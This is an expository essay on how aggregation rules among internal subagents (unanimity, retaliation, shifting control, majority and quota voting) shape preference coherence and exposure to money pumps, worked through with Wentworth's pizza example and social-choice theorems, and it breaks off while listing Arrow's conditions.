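# How Aggregation Rules Among Internal Subagents Affect Coherence and Exploitability

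## Preferences, subagents and the question at issue

A subagent is a part of a decision-maker that has its own ranking of outcomes. The decision-maker may be a person who wants both to finish some work and to see friends, a firm with several partners, a market of traders, or a machine with more than one objective. Since the decision-maker can do only one thing at a time, it needs a procedure, called an aggregation rule, to turn these rankings into a single choice. For example, a firm's partners might act only when they all agree, or they might vote.

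The aggregation rule matters because subagents that are each sensible can form a group that is not. The group may reach different outcomes depending on which proposal came first, or it may pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. "Coherence" usually refers loosely to the absence of such faults, and a decision-maker is exploitable if somebody could profit from them by offering the right trades in the right order. Both ideas depend on a few terms from decision theory.

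### Preference relations

A preference relation records how an agent ranks pairs of options. An agent weakly prefers B to A if it considers B at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines two further relations in terms of weak preference. The agent strictly prefers B to A if it weakly prefers B to A but does not weakly prefer A to B. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. A preference graph is a diagram of strict preferences, with an arrow from X to Y when an agent holding X would switch to Y if offered it.

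| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | For any two options, the agent prefers one or ranks the two exactly equal | A shopper who cares only about price can rank any two tins on the shelf |
| Transitive | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A | Someone who likes tea at least as much as water, and coffee at least as much as tea, likes coffee at least as much as water |
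| Acyclic | No chain of preferred moves leads back to its starting point | A tenant who would move from Leeds to York, and from York to London, would not then move from London to Leeds |
| Total order | Complete and transitive, with no ties | Runners in their order of finish, when there is no dead heat |
| Path-dependent | The end point depends on the starting point or on the order of the offers | A diner who takes either topping over none, and never swaps one for the other, ends with whichever came first |

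Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain ranks each cup equal to the next, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. These preferences violate transitivity, which would require the first and last cups to be ranked equal too. They are still acyclic, because no chain of strict preferences leads back to the cup it started from.

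Completeness is the most disputed of these properties, partly because there is disagreement over what a preference is. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, since an agent who has to pick will pick something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may have no judgement on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Many decision theorists therefore settle for a weaker requirement, taken from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it must be possible to fill in the missing preferences without breaking transitivity.

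Preferences can also be missing for different reasons. There may be a single answer that the person would find with a little reflection, or several answers that would do equally well. There may also be no answer, as with a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. They may be indifferent, ranking the two exactly equal, or they may have no ranking of them at all. Adding a dollar to the egg distinguishes these cases. Someone who was indifferent would now take the egg. Many people would still have no preference between the egg and the album, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. These people have a preferential gap between the egg and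 the album.

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes the attitude as "insensitive to mild sweetening" and says it can feel like tortured ambivalence. The test also works in reverse, by taking a dollar away. Without some such test, the distinction between indifference and a gap would be empty. As Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) makes clear, relabelling every indifference as a gap in an agent with complete preferences would not make the agent any easier to exploit.

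An agent can care about two things without having a preferential gap. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who values apples and oranges and is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. This consumer has two objectives but a settled rate of exchange between them, so adding an orange to either bundle would make the consumer prefer it. A gap appears only if the consumer has no such rate. Likewise, whether two subagents that want different things leave the whole agent with a preferential gap depends on how their preferences combine.

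### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices among gambles all fit one such function. It values a gamble at the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability,

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

and prefers the gamble with the higher total. Take a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

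John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central theorem about such agents in 1944. An agent's preferences over gambles have this form if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
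- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option C.

Because of the "only if", a single preferential gap disqualifies an agent. The theorem does not establish whether the disqualified agent loses anything. Showing that it does requires a separate argument, usually the money pump.

### Dominated strategies and money pumps

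A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent into a dominated strategy.

Gustafsson gives an example of preferences that can expose someone to a money pump. A woman takes her coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when she cannot taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. She can taste a difference of two lumps, and then she prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

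She starts with the one-lump cup and pays a cent each time she swaps for a cup she prefers. She swaps one lump for three, three for two, and two for one. She now has her original cup and is three cents poorer, and the seller can start again. This argument requires two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on preferences. The agent must be able to rank combinations of goods and money, and at every stage the swap must be worth some amount of money to her, however small.

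An obvious reply is that she should look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can take the first swap, refuse the second and keep the three-lump cup. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. The seller first asks for a cent to go away and leave her with her one-lump cup. If she refuses, he will offer two lumps in exchange for it, and if she refuses that as well, three lumps. She reasons backwards:

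1. At the last offer she would accept, since she prefers three lumps to one.
2. The middle offer is therefore really a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two.
3. The first offer is therefore really a choice between one lump, less a cent, and two lumps. She prefers one lump by more than a cent, so she pays.

She has paid for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew what was coming. This kind of pump is called forcing because her preferences require her to take each step, whereas in a non-forcing pump they only permit it. The difference matters a lot for incomplete preferences, because an agent with a preferential gap can often refuse the harmful step without going against any preference. Philosophers disagree about whether a forcing pump exists against such an agent, but the case for one against an agent with cyclic preferences is much stronger.

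The coffee drinker is also a first example of aggregation if we treat her as two parts, one that cares about health and one that cares about taste. The health part prefers one lump to two and two to three. The taste part prefers three lumps to one because three is sweeter, but it detects no other difference. Neither part's preferences are cyclic. The cycle comes from the rule that combines them, which lets the taste part decide whenever it detects a difference and the health part decide otherwise.

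### Two subagents and four pizzas

The standard example in the debate about subagents comes from John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. There are four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. One subagent cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms. In the simplest numbers:

| Pizza | Utility to the pepperoni subagent | Utility to the mushroom subagent |
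|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each subagent meets the standards above because its ranking of the four pizzas is complete and transitive. The two subagents both prefer the pizza with both toppings to plain cheese. They disagree only about pepperoni versus mushroom, and how the whole agent handles that choice depends on the aggregation rule.

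Under the unanimity rule, a change happens only if no subagent objects, so each subagent holds a veto. A majority rule picks the option most subagents prefer, so it is of little help with fewer than three. A weighted sum multiplies each subagent's utility by a fixed weight, adds the results and picks the pizza with the highest total. Other rules are closer to how people describe their inner conflicts. With retaliation, a subagent that does not get its way makes the outcome worse for the other one. With state-dependent dominance, the present situation determines which subagent is in control, so the mushroom subagent might take over whenever there is pepperoni on the table. Subagents might also make a contract in which each gives up some of its vetoes in return for something it values more.

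A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so the two 1s in the table do not mean that the subagents want their toppings equally badly. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would represent the traveller's preferences among the cities as well as 0, 3/4 and 1 do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory explains that, for this reason, utilities of different agents are not comparable without further assumptions. Doubling the mushroom subagent's numbers leaves its preferences unchanged, but mushroom then beats pepperoni in a plain sum. The weights in a weighted sum therefore have to come from something other than the subagents' own preferences, whereas the unanimity rule needs only their rankings.

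### Where the question came from

According to *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), Wentworth started by wanting to know the utility function of the world's financial markets. Markets are the textbook case of a system that is hard to exploit, and a loose reading of the money-pump arguments suggests that any such system must be maximising something.

Wentworth argued in 2019 that a market in general has no utility function, because the distribution of wealth among its traders changes as they trade and affects what the market does next. Two markets with the same prices today may hold different portfolios tomorrow because different traders became rich earlier. Traders also won't vote spontaneously to redistribute their wealth, so the market never moves from one distribution to another on its own. Wentworth read this as an incomplete preference, and he took a missing preference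 to mean that the system keeps whatever it has. Someone with no preference in this sense between pepperoni and mushroom pizza won't swap whichever one they are given for the other, whereas someone who is indifferent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free.

He then claimed more generally that any system whose preferences are deterministic and free of cycles can be represented as a committee of utility maximisers that acts only by unanimous agreement. He offered this as a theoretical basis for the old idea that a human mind consists of competing parts that negotiate with one another.

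A reader commented under the post that the unanimity rule, rather than the subagents, accounted for the resulting preferences. The reader kept the two pizza subagents, replaced the vetoes with retaliation or with shifting control, and got a different preference graph each time, one of them with a cycle. Since some rule could apparently produce almost any graph, the reader suspected that talk of subagents might add nothing. The reader also allowed for a more charitable reading, in which "this mind is made of subagents" is a claim about what happens inside the mind, not a prediction about its choices. Wentworth agreed that the structure accounted for most of the result. He added that a veto structure can exist where nobody would think to look for a committee, such as in a market, where each trader cares only about their own goods and can refuse any trade.

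That exchange mixes two questions. The first is what behaviour each rule produces, which can be worked out definitely once the subagents and the rule are fixed. The second is whether a subagent model rules out any behaviour when the rule is left unspecified. Suppose a diner swaps pepperoni for mushroom, then a minute later swaps mushroom for pepperoni, and pays each time. The two pizza subagents cannot be running this diner by unanimity, because the pepperoni subagent would have vetoed the first swap and the mushroom subagent the second. But they could be using another rule, such as one that gives control to whichever subagent did not get its preferred pizza last time.

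## Worked examples: the same subagents under different rules

The first four examples use the same two pizza subagents as before and change only the aggregation rule. Each subagent still gets a utility of 1 from a pizza with its own topping and 0 from a pizza without it. Majority voting comes last because it needs a third subagent.

In each example, a trader with a stock of pizzas chooses which to offer and in what order, and charges a cent per swap. The whole accepts whenever its preference graph has an arrow from the pizza it holds to the pizza on offer. If the graph has no cycle, the whole never returns to a pizza it has given up, so with four pizzas it makes at most three swaps and pays at most three cents. If the graph has a cycle, the trader can keep offering swaps around it until the whole runs out of money.

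We assume that the subagent that wants a swap pays for it with its own money, and that the other subagent doesn't mind. If they shared their money, vetoes would block most of the sales. For example, the mushroom subagent would refuse to pay for pepperoni, because it would have a cent less and still no mushrooms. The only swap both would pay for is the one from plain cheese to the pizza with both toppings.

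### Unanimity

Under the unanimity rule the graph has two branches:

- cheese → pepperoni → both
- cheese → mushroom → both

An agent holding a plain cheese pizza accepts either pepperoni or mushroom, because one subagent gains and the other loses nothing. Once it has one topping, it accepts the other for the same reason. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because the subagent that would lose its topping vetoes the swap.

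The trader can earn two cents by selling the agent a pizza with one topping and then a pizza with both. Each cent buys a topping that one subagent wants, and the sales then stop. If the trader has only single-topping pizzas, the result is path-dependent, because the agent as a whole keeps whichever pizza it gets first. If the trader ever offers a pizza with both toppings, the agent ends up with that one, regardless of earlier trades.

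The graph does not determine which topping someone holding plain cheese gets when they have to choose between pepperoni and mushroom. A reader of Wentworth's post raised this case, and Wentworth replied that the choice depends on internal details that the preferences leave out. He thought this was usually harmless, because in a market the undetermined part is hidden. If somebody offers a market $5,000 for five Apple shares, the traders can divide the sale among themselves in various ways, but the market as a whole makes the same trade. This argument applies less well to the pizza, because the choice of topping is visible from outside.

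The missing preference between pepperoni and mushroom does not yet rule out a utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers some option B to another option A, but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. They argue that acyclic preferences without this pattern always fit a utility function with ties. Their method is to put each option in a set of its own, merge any two sets that have no preferences between them, and repeat until no more sets can merge. With the four pizzas there is only one merger, of pepperoni with mushroom, and the remaining sets are easy to number:

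| Pizza | Utility to the whole |
|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 |
| Both | 2 |

An agent that was truly indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom would swap them freely, but this one refuses. Wentworth and Lorell consider the difference unimportant in practice. They suggest thinking of an agent with a small bid/ask spread, like a currency dealer who buys at a slightly lower price than they sell. Such an agent needs some incentive before it will swap two things of equal value.

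However, this equivalence fails once money is among the options. Add a fifth option, a pepperoni pizza with a cent for the pepperoni subagent. The whole prefers this to the ordinary pepperoni pizza, because one subagent gains a cent and the other doesn't care. But it still has no preference between mushroom and either of the pepperoni pizzas, since a veto blocks every swap. The preferences are now strongly incomplete, and the utility function would have to satisfy

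u(mushroom) = u(pepperoni), u(mushroom) = u(pepperoni + 1¢), and u(pepperoni + 1¢) > u(pepperoni),

which is impossible.

A bid/ask spread can't explain the refusals either. An agent with a spread of half a cent would give up mushroom for pepperoni and a cent, and a large enough payment would overcome any spread. But the mushroom subagent vetoes the swap however much the pepperoni subagent receives. Adding a payment is the same test that distinguished indifference from a preferential gap in the choice between the egg and the wedding album. The four pizzas alone are too few to reveal the gap.

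The vetoes also make the whole turn down free money. If a trader offered to pay the pepperoni subagent a cent to swap mushroom for pepperoni, and later to pay the mushroom subagent a cent to swap back, the whole would refuse both times. Whether it should have found a way to accept these gains is a separate question from whether a trader can drain its money.

### Mutual retaliation

Now suppose a subagent that doesn't get its topping can take control long enough to scrape off the other subagent's topping. People sometimes describe their own conflicts this way. For example, someone may say that their ambition spoiled a holiday by filling it with thoughts of work.

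The reader who first compared these rules assumed that the whole can always remove a topping but can't always get a new one. Starting with pepperoni, the mushroom subagent scrapes it off and leaves plain cheese. The pepperoni subagent does the same to mushrooms. Neither has any complaint about the pizza with both toppings, so the graph is:

- pepperoni → cheese → both
- mushroom → cheese → both

The whole still has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, but the path dependence is gone. It ends up with both toppings if anyone ever offers them and with plain cheese if nobody does, regardless of what it started with or the order of the offers. These preferences are not strongly incomplete either, and a utility function with a tie fits them: 0 for pepperoni and for mushroom, 1 for cheese and 2 for both. Adding a pepperoni pizza with a cent would again make the preferences strongly incomplete,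 but this would matter less here because the whole trades any single-topping pizza for cheese as soon as it can.

A trader who charged for every swap could earn two cents, one for replacing pepperoni with cheese and one for replacing cheese with both toppings. In practice the trader would earn only the second cent, because the mushroom subagent can scrape off the pepperoni for free.

The graph has no arrow from cheese to pepperoni because the pepperoni subagent foresees that the mushroom subagent would scrape the pepperoni off. Under unanimity, the whole agent would buy pepperoni, since the pepperoni subagent wants it and the mushroom subagent loses nothing when it arrives. Under retaliation, a short-sighted pepperoni subagent would also pay a cent for it, the mushroom subagent would scrape it off, and the trader could sell it again. The graph would then have a cycle between cheese and pepperoni,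 and the trader would earn a cent each time round. Retaliation therefore gives an acyclic graph only if the subagents look ahead or nobody is selling single toppings.

Mutual retaliation also shows that path independence can lead to a worse outcome. An agent that starts with pepperoni and is never offered both toppings would keep its pepperoni under unanimity. Under mutual retaliation it ends up with plain cheese, which is worse for the pepperoni subagent and no better for the mushroom subagent. The mushroom subagent's retaliation makes sense only as a threat to keep the pepperoni subagent from ordering pepperoni in the first place, or as spite.

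### One-sided retaliation

If only the mushroom subagent retaliates, perhaps because the pepperoni subagent is weaker or kinder, the graph is a single line:

- pepperoni → cheese → mushroom → both

The mushroom subagent removes pepperoni from any pizza that has no mushrooms. Mushrooms can then be added to the plain cheese pizza, because the pepperoni subagent has no pepperoni left to lose and does not retaliate. Adding pepperoni to the mushroom pizza pleases the pepperoni subagent, and the mushroom subagent doesn't mind.

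This is a total order, and the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 represent it. The trader can earn up to three cents, or two if scraping is free, and then has nothing more to sell. By the usual tests, this whole is more coherent than the one that used the unanimity rule.

The reader illustrated the rule with an example from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Pepperoni stands for work, mushroom for friendship, plain cheese for burnout (with neither), and the last pizza for a life with both. Someone works so much that they have no time for friends. The part of them that wants friends can't provide any, but it can make work impossible, so the person burns out. While burnt out, they are open to seeing friends, and once they have friends, they can go back to work.

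An observer who recorded only these moves would conclude that the person prefers burnout to work. But neither part of the person prefers it:

| Move | Pepperoni (work) subagent | Mushroom (friendship) subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni → cheese | loses 1 | no change |
| Cheese → mushroom | no change | gains 1 |
| Mushroom → both | gains 1 | no change |

Whether the first move is a loss depends on whose preferences count. A money-pump argument compares an agent's choices with its own preferences. The whole agent prefers cheese to pepperoni, so it has improved its position by that standard. But keeping the pepperoni would have been better for one of the two subagents and worse for neither. The harm is most obvious if no further offers come, because the whole agent then stays at plain cheese.

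Whether the whole prefers burnout to work depends again on the disputed question of what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, the whole does prefer burnout. If it is a judgement, it is hard to say who has made it, because one part thinks work is better than burnout and the other is indifferent between them.

No weighted sum of the toppings can produce this total order, even if negative weights are allowed. Suppose pepperoni has weight a and mushroom has weight b. The four pizzas are then worth 0 for cheese, a for pepperoni, b for mushroom and a + b for both. The order ranks pepperoni below cheese, so a must be negative. But it also ranks the pizza with both toppings above mushroom alone, so a + b must be greater than b, which requires a to be positive.

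A single person could have these tastes, by disliking pepperoni on its own and liking it with mushrooms. Nobody could tell this person from the two subagents by watching which pizzas they chose. A whole that uses a weighted sum, with both weights positive and the larger one on mushrooms, has the graph cheese → pepperoni → mushroom → both. This is also a total order, and no swap makes one subagent worse off without helping the other. Both wholes would pass a test for complete and transitive preferences, but only the first gives up a topping that neither subagent wanted removed for its own sake.

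### Power that shifts with the situation

For state-dependent dominance, suppose that a subagent loses its power when it gets its topping and the other doesn't. With pepperoni on the table, the mushroom subagent is in charge and accepts any pizza with mushrooms. With mushrooms on the table, the pepperoni subagent is in charge. If the swaps from plain cheese are the same as under unanimity, the graph is:

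- cheese → pepperoni, mushroom or both
- pepperoni → mushroom or both
- mushroom → pepperoni or both

Pepperoni and mushroom now form a cycle. No utility function fits, because it would have to assign each pizza a higher number than the other. The trader sells mushroom for pepperoni, then pepperoni for mushroom, and earns two cents a round. Each subagent pays one cent per round, and they end up with the pizza they started with. Neither subagent is content with the other's preferred topping alone, but both are content with a pizza that has both toppings, so the trader has to avoid offering one.

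The reader adapted this rule from a story about the planet Zyzzx Prime in *Five Planets In Search Of A Sci-Fi Story*, a set of comic sketches by the blogger Scott Alexander. The planet's inhabitants descend from a barnacle-like creature that eats its own brain after using it to find a good place to settle. They no longer eat their brains, but when one reaches a high enough social status, hormones make it much less intelligent. Brilliant candidates therefore become terrible rulers as soon as they take office. The inhabitants try monarchy, democracy and dictatorship, and one pointless revolution follows another.

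The inhabitants also try to find a cure, but their best scientists lose their ability as they become successful, and the officials who run the research institutes reject a proposal to abolish tenure. The pizza subagents would have similar trouble ending their cycle, because the subagent with the power to stop is always the one that wants the next swap, and the one that is happy with the present pizza has no power.

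Looking ahead helps the subagents avoid repeated swaps. Suppose the trader will make a fixed number of offers, each for the one topping the whole does not have. Both subagents know the number and care only about which pizza they end up with. Whichever subagent is in charge at the last offer accepts it. At the offer before that, the subagent in charge does better to refuse, because if it accepts, the other subagent will take control and reverse the swap. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, so the whole makes only the final swap and pays one cent. The trader can drain the whole's money only if the subagents are short-sighted or do not know when the offers will end.

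### Whether hidden state removes a cycle

Some cycles only appear to exist because the description of the options omits something that affects the choice. *Why Subagents?* describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. A graph of the cities alone has arrows in both directions between New York and Boston, just as it would between pepperoni and mushroom.

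Wentworth's repair is to split each city according to how the traveller got there:

- Boston (from Washington) → New York (from Washington)
- New York (from Philadelphia) → Boston (from Philadelphia)

There is no longer a cycle. The traveller's origin is a hidden state, meaning a fact about the system that affects its choices but isn't part of its options. Travelling between New York and Boston doesn't change the origin, so a traveller from Washington moves to New York and stays there. No direct route connects the two versions of New York, which differ in the traveller's origin.

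The same repair fails for the pizza subagents when power shifts. The natural hidden state to add is which subagent is in charge, but the topping already determines that. The mushroom subagent is always in charge when there is pepperoni, and the pepperoni subagent when there are mushrooms. The longer description therefore has the same cycle:

- pepperoni (mushroom subagent in charge) → mushroom (pepperoni subagent in charge) → pepperoni (mushroom subagent in charge)

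In the travel example, the label separates the two directions of travel, because no single traveller ever has both preferences. In the pizza example, each swap changes the label to the value that makes the whole agent want to swap back.

A different kind of memory does help. One of Wentworth's readers suggested that cycles might not matter much to an agent with a cycle detector, since it would lose only a little before noticing. Wentworth replied that such an agent has no true cycle, because the detector is part of its state and the detector has changed. Suppose the pizza subagents start with pepperoni, swap to mushroom and swap back, and the detector then blocks any further swaps between the two:

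- pepperoni (detector off) → mushroom (detector off) → pepperoni (detector on)

This graph ends after two swaps. The whole loses two cents and gains nothing in return, but the trader can't repeat the swaps.

Another reader described a diner who is always dissatisfied with their current topping and prefers any topping they haven't tried. This diner resembles the whole with shifting power, but never goes back to an old topping. Wentworth said a committee could represent these preferences if each state included the current topping and the set of toppings tried so far. With two toppings there are four states, and the trader earns at most one cent by swapping toppings. With ten toppings there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 states, but the trader earns at most nine cents. He added that it would be more natural to model the diner as learning what each topping tastes like.

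Memory protects the whole only if it changes which offers the whole accepts. Suppose the pizza subagents only count their swaps. The states are then pepperoni after no swaps, mushroom after one, pepperoni after two, and so on. No state ever repeats, so the graph has no cycle, but the trader still earns a cent at every step. Adding the full history to the description of each state removes any cycle from the graph in the same way. With unlimited memory, then, an acyclic graph doesn't guarantee protection from exploitation, because the chain of swaps can go on forever.

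Hidden state may also change without a trade. Suppose the pepperoni subagent is in charge every morning and the mushroom subagent every evening. The graph has one arrow from mushroom to pepperoni in the morning and another from pepperoni to mushroom in the evening. There is no cycle of preferred moves, since neither subagent chooses the change between morning and evening. But a trader who offers a swap every morning and evening can earn two cents a day. Wentworth's traveller would have the same problem if something kept switching their origin between Washington and Philadelphia. An acyclic graph of full states limits the trader's earnings only if the number of states is finite and only trades move the system between them.

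### Majority voting

With only the two pizza subagents, majority voting produces the same graph as unanimity if indifferent subagents abstain and a tie means no change. Each topping beats plain cheese by one vote to none, and pepperoni ties with mushroom.

Three subagents can produce a cycle even though nobody's power shifts and nobody retaliates. Suppose they are choosing between anchovies (A), basil (B) and capers (C). The first ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. They vote on one pair at a time:

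| Vote | First subagent | Second subagent | Third subagent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

The group prefers anchovies to basil, basil to capers, and capers to anchovies. If each arrow points to the topping the group prefers, the graph is A → C → B → A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Each subagent's own ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function fits the group's choices.

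A trader can swap the group's anchovies for capers, the capers for basil, and the basil for anchovies, charging a cent each time. Two subagents support each swap and can split the cent between them. Each subagent supports two of the three swaps, so each has paid one cent by the time the group has its anchovies back. All three would rather have kept the anchovies and the money, even though a majority approved every swap.

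Looking ahead doesn't solve this problem, although it did when power shifted between two subagents. The forcing pump that worked on Gustafsson's coffee drinker, whose preferences form the same kind of cycle, works here too. The trader asks a group with anchovies for a cent to go away. If the group refuses, the trader will offer basil, and if it refuses that too, capers. The subagents know that capers would win the last vote, and that basil would therefore win the vote before it. The first and third subagents prefer anchovies to basil by more than a cent, so the group pays.

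The group could adopt a rule that an option can't return once it has lost a vote, which would work like a cycle detector. The trader could then sell capers and basil to a group that started with anchovies, but couldn't sell the anchovies back. The rule removes the cycle but makes the outcome path-dependent. If the group votes on capers first and basil second, it ends up with basil. If it votes on basil first, basil loses to anchovies and is eliminated, and capers then beat anchovies. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose between basil and capers, even though the subagents and their rankings are the same.

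The rules compare as follows, with the trader's earnings calculated at a cent for every swap, including those that only remove a topping:

| Rule | Graph | Path-dependent? | Most the trader can earn | Waste for the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Acyclic, with pepperoni and mushroom unranked; strongly incomplete once small sums of money count | Yes, unless someone offers both toppings | 2 cents | No swap harms a member, but the whole may miss gains |
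| Mutual retaliation | Acyclic, with pepperoni and mushroom unranked | No | 2 cents, if the subagents look ahead | One member loses a topping and the other gains nothing |
| One-sided retaliation | Total order | No | 3 cents, if the subagents look ahead | The pepperoni subagent loses its topping and the other gains nothing |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on mushrooms | Total order | No | 3 cents | None |
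| State-dependent dominance | Cycle between pepperoni and mushroom | Yes, unless someone offers both toppings | No limit, if the subagents are short-sighted | Each member loses a cent per round |
| Majority of three | Cycle through all three options | Yes | No limit, if the subagents are short-sighted | Each member loses a cent per round |

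## Theorems from rules to preferences

A rule that works for the subagents in the pizza examples might fail for subagents with other tastes. Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how groups turn individual rankings into decisions, has theorems that cover any number of subagents with any rankings. Most of this work was about voters, but the mathematics applies wherever a rule combines several rankings.

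### Unanimity

Suppose that each of n subagents has a complete and transitive ranking, and that the whole weakly prefers B to A exactly when every subagent does. The whole's preferences are then transitive:

1. If the whole weakly prefers B to A and C to B, so does every subagent.
2. Each subagent's own ranking is transitive, so every subagent weakly prefers C to A, and therefore the whole does too.

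Transitive preferences are always acyclic, so a committee with vetoes never cycles through options, whatever its members want. Its preferences are complete only if no two members strictly disagree about any pair of options, which is unlikely in a large committee. If n subagents rank the options at random and without ties, they all agree about a given pair with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 1/2 for two subagents, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten.

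### Quotas

A quota rule is less strict. The whole prefers Y to X if at least q of the n subagents do. Majority voting among three subagents has a quota of two, and unanimity has a quota of n if we leave ties aside. With m options, a quota rule can never produce a cycle if and only if

q > n(m − 1)/m.

To prove this, suppose there is a cycle of k steps, where k is at most m, and count the subagents' objections. At least q subagents support each step, so at most n − q object to it, and there are at most k(n − q) objections in total. But every subagent must object at least once, because a subagent that supported every step would have a cyclic ranking. So k(n − q) must be at least n. Since k is at most m, this is impossible if m(n − q) is less than n, which is the condition above rearranged.

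If the condition fails, we can construct a cycle. Arrange the m options in a circle and divide the subagents into m groups of at most n − q members. Each group ranks the options in order around the circle, starting from a different option. Only one group then opposes each step around the circle, so at least q subagents support it. The three subagents who chose between anchovies, basil and capers are an example with one subagent in each group.

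With five subagents and four options, n(m − 1)/m is 3.75, so four votes are enough to prevent cycles. Each step of a cycle would have at most one objector, and four steps would have at most four. The fifth subagent would have to support every step, which it can't do. Three votes are too few, and four become too few when there is a fifth option:

| Options | n(m − 1)/m for five subagents | Smallest safe quota |
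|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.17 | 5 |

The failure occurs with five options, for example, when five subagents rank them ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, from best to worst. Four of the five prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, four prefer C to D, four prefer D to E, and four prefer E to A.

In general, once there are at least as many options as subagents, only unanimity is guaranteed to avoid cycles. A rule that requires 99 votes out of 100 can't cycle with 99 options but can with 100. An agent that deals in money or quantities of goods usually has far more options than subagents.

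The Nakamura number covers cases that a quota can't describe, where some subagents have more power than others. A winning coalition is a group of subagents with enough power to make a change, and the Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2011) shows that every set of rankings leaves some option unbeaten if and only if there are fewer options than this number. For a quota rule, the number is n/(n − q), rounded up. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) traces this formula to work from the 1970s. This formula gives the same condition as the count of objections.

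The Nakamura number is infinite if one subagent belongs to every winning coalition. That subagent has a veto, and cycles are impossible because every change has to move up its ranking. So a single veto is enough. Suppose the first of the three topping subagents must approve every change, along with at least one of the others. As before, their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and second subagents agree to swap capers for basil, and the first and third agree to swap basil for anchovies. The first subagent then vetoes a return to capers, so the graph is:

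- capers → basil → anchovies

These preferences are acyclic but not transitive, because the group would refuse to swap capers directly for anchovies. Only the first subagent wants that swap. A trader can still move the group from capers to anchovies by offering basil in between, which leaves the other two subagents worse off than when they started.

### The order of majority votes

The order of the majority votes determined which topping the three subagents ended up with. With four options, majority votes can even lead to something that everybody dislikes. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, describe an example that fits the same three subagents. Add dill (D), which each of them ranks just below capers, so the rankings become ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. The group starts with capers and receives three offers:

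1. The first and second subagents vote to swap capers for basil.
2. The first and third vote to swap basil for anchovies.
3. The second and third vote to swap anchovies for dill.

The group now has dill, although all three subagents prefer capers, and it is stuck there unless someone offers capers or basil again. Two swaps can't leave the group with an option that every subagent likes less than the original, because the two majorities share at least one member, who approved both swaps and so prefers the final option to the original. Nehring and colleagues also prove that when a group is ranking options, some order of votes always avoids the problem, so whoever sets the order can protect the group or harm it.

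The problem is worse when options differ in several dimensions, such as the amounts of two goods. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proves that a series of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. Someone who controls the offers can therefore get the group to choose almost any option.

### Arrow's theorem

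Many other voting rules have been proposed, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about all of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it with five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete and transitive rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
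- Weak Pareto: if every subagent strictly prefers X to Y, so does the whole.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the whole's preference between X and Y depends only on how the subagents rank X against Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no subagent whose strict preferences the whole always shares, regardless of what the others want.

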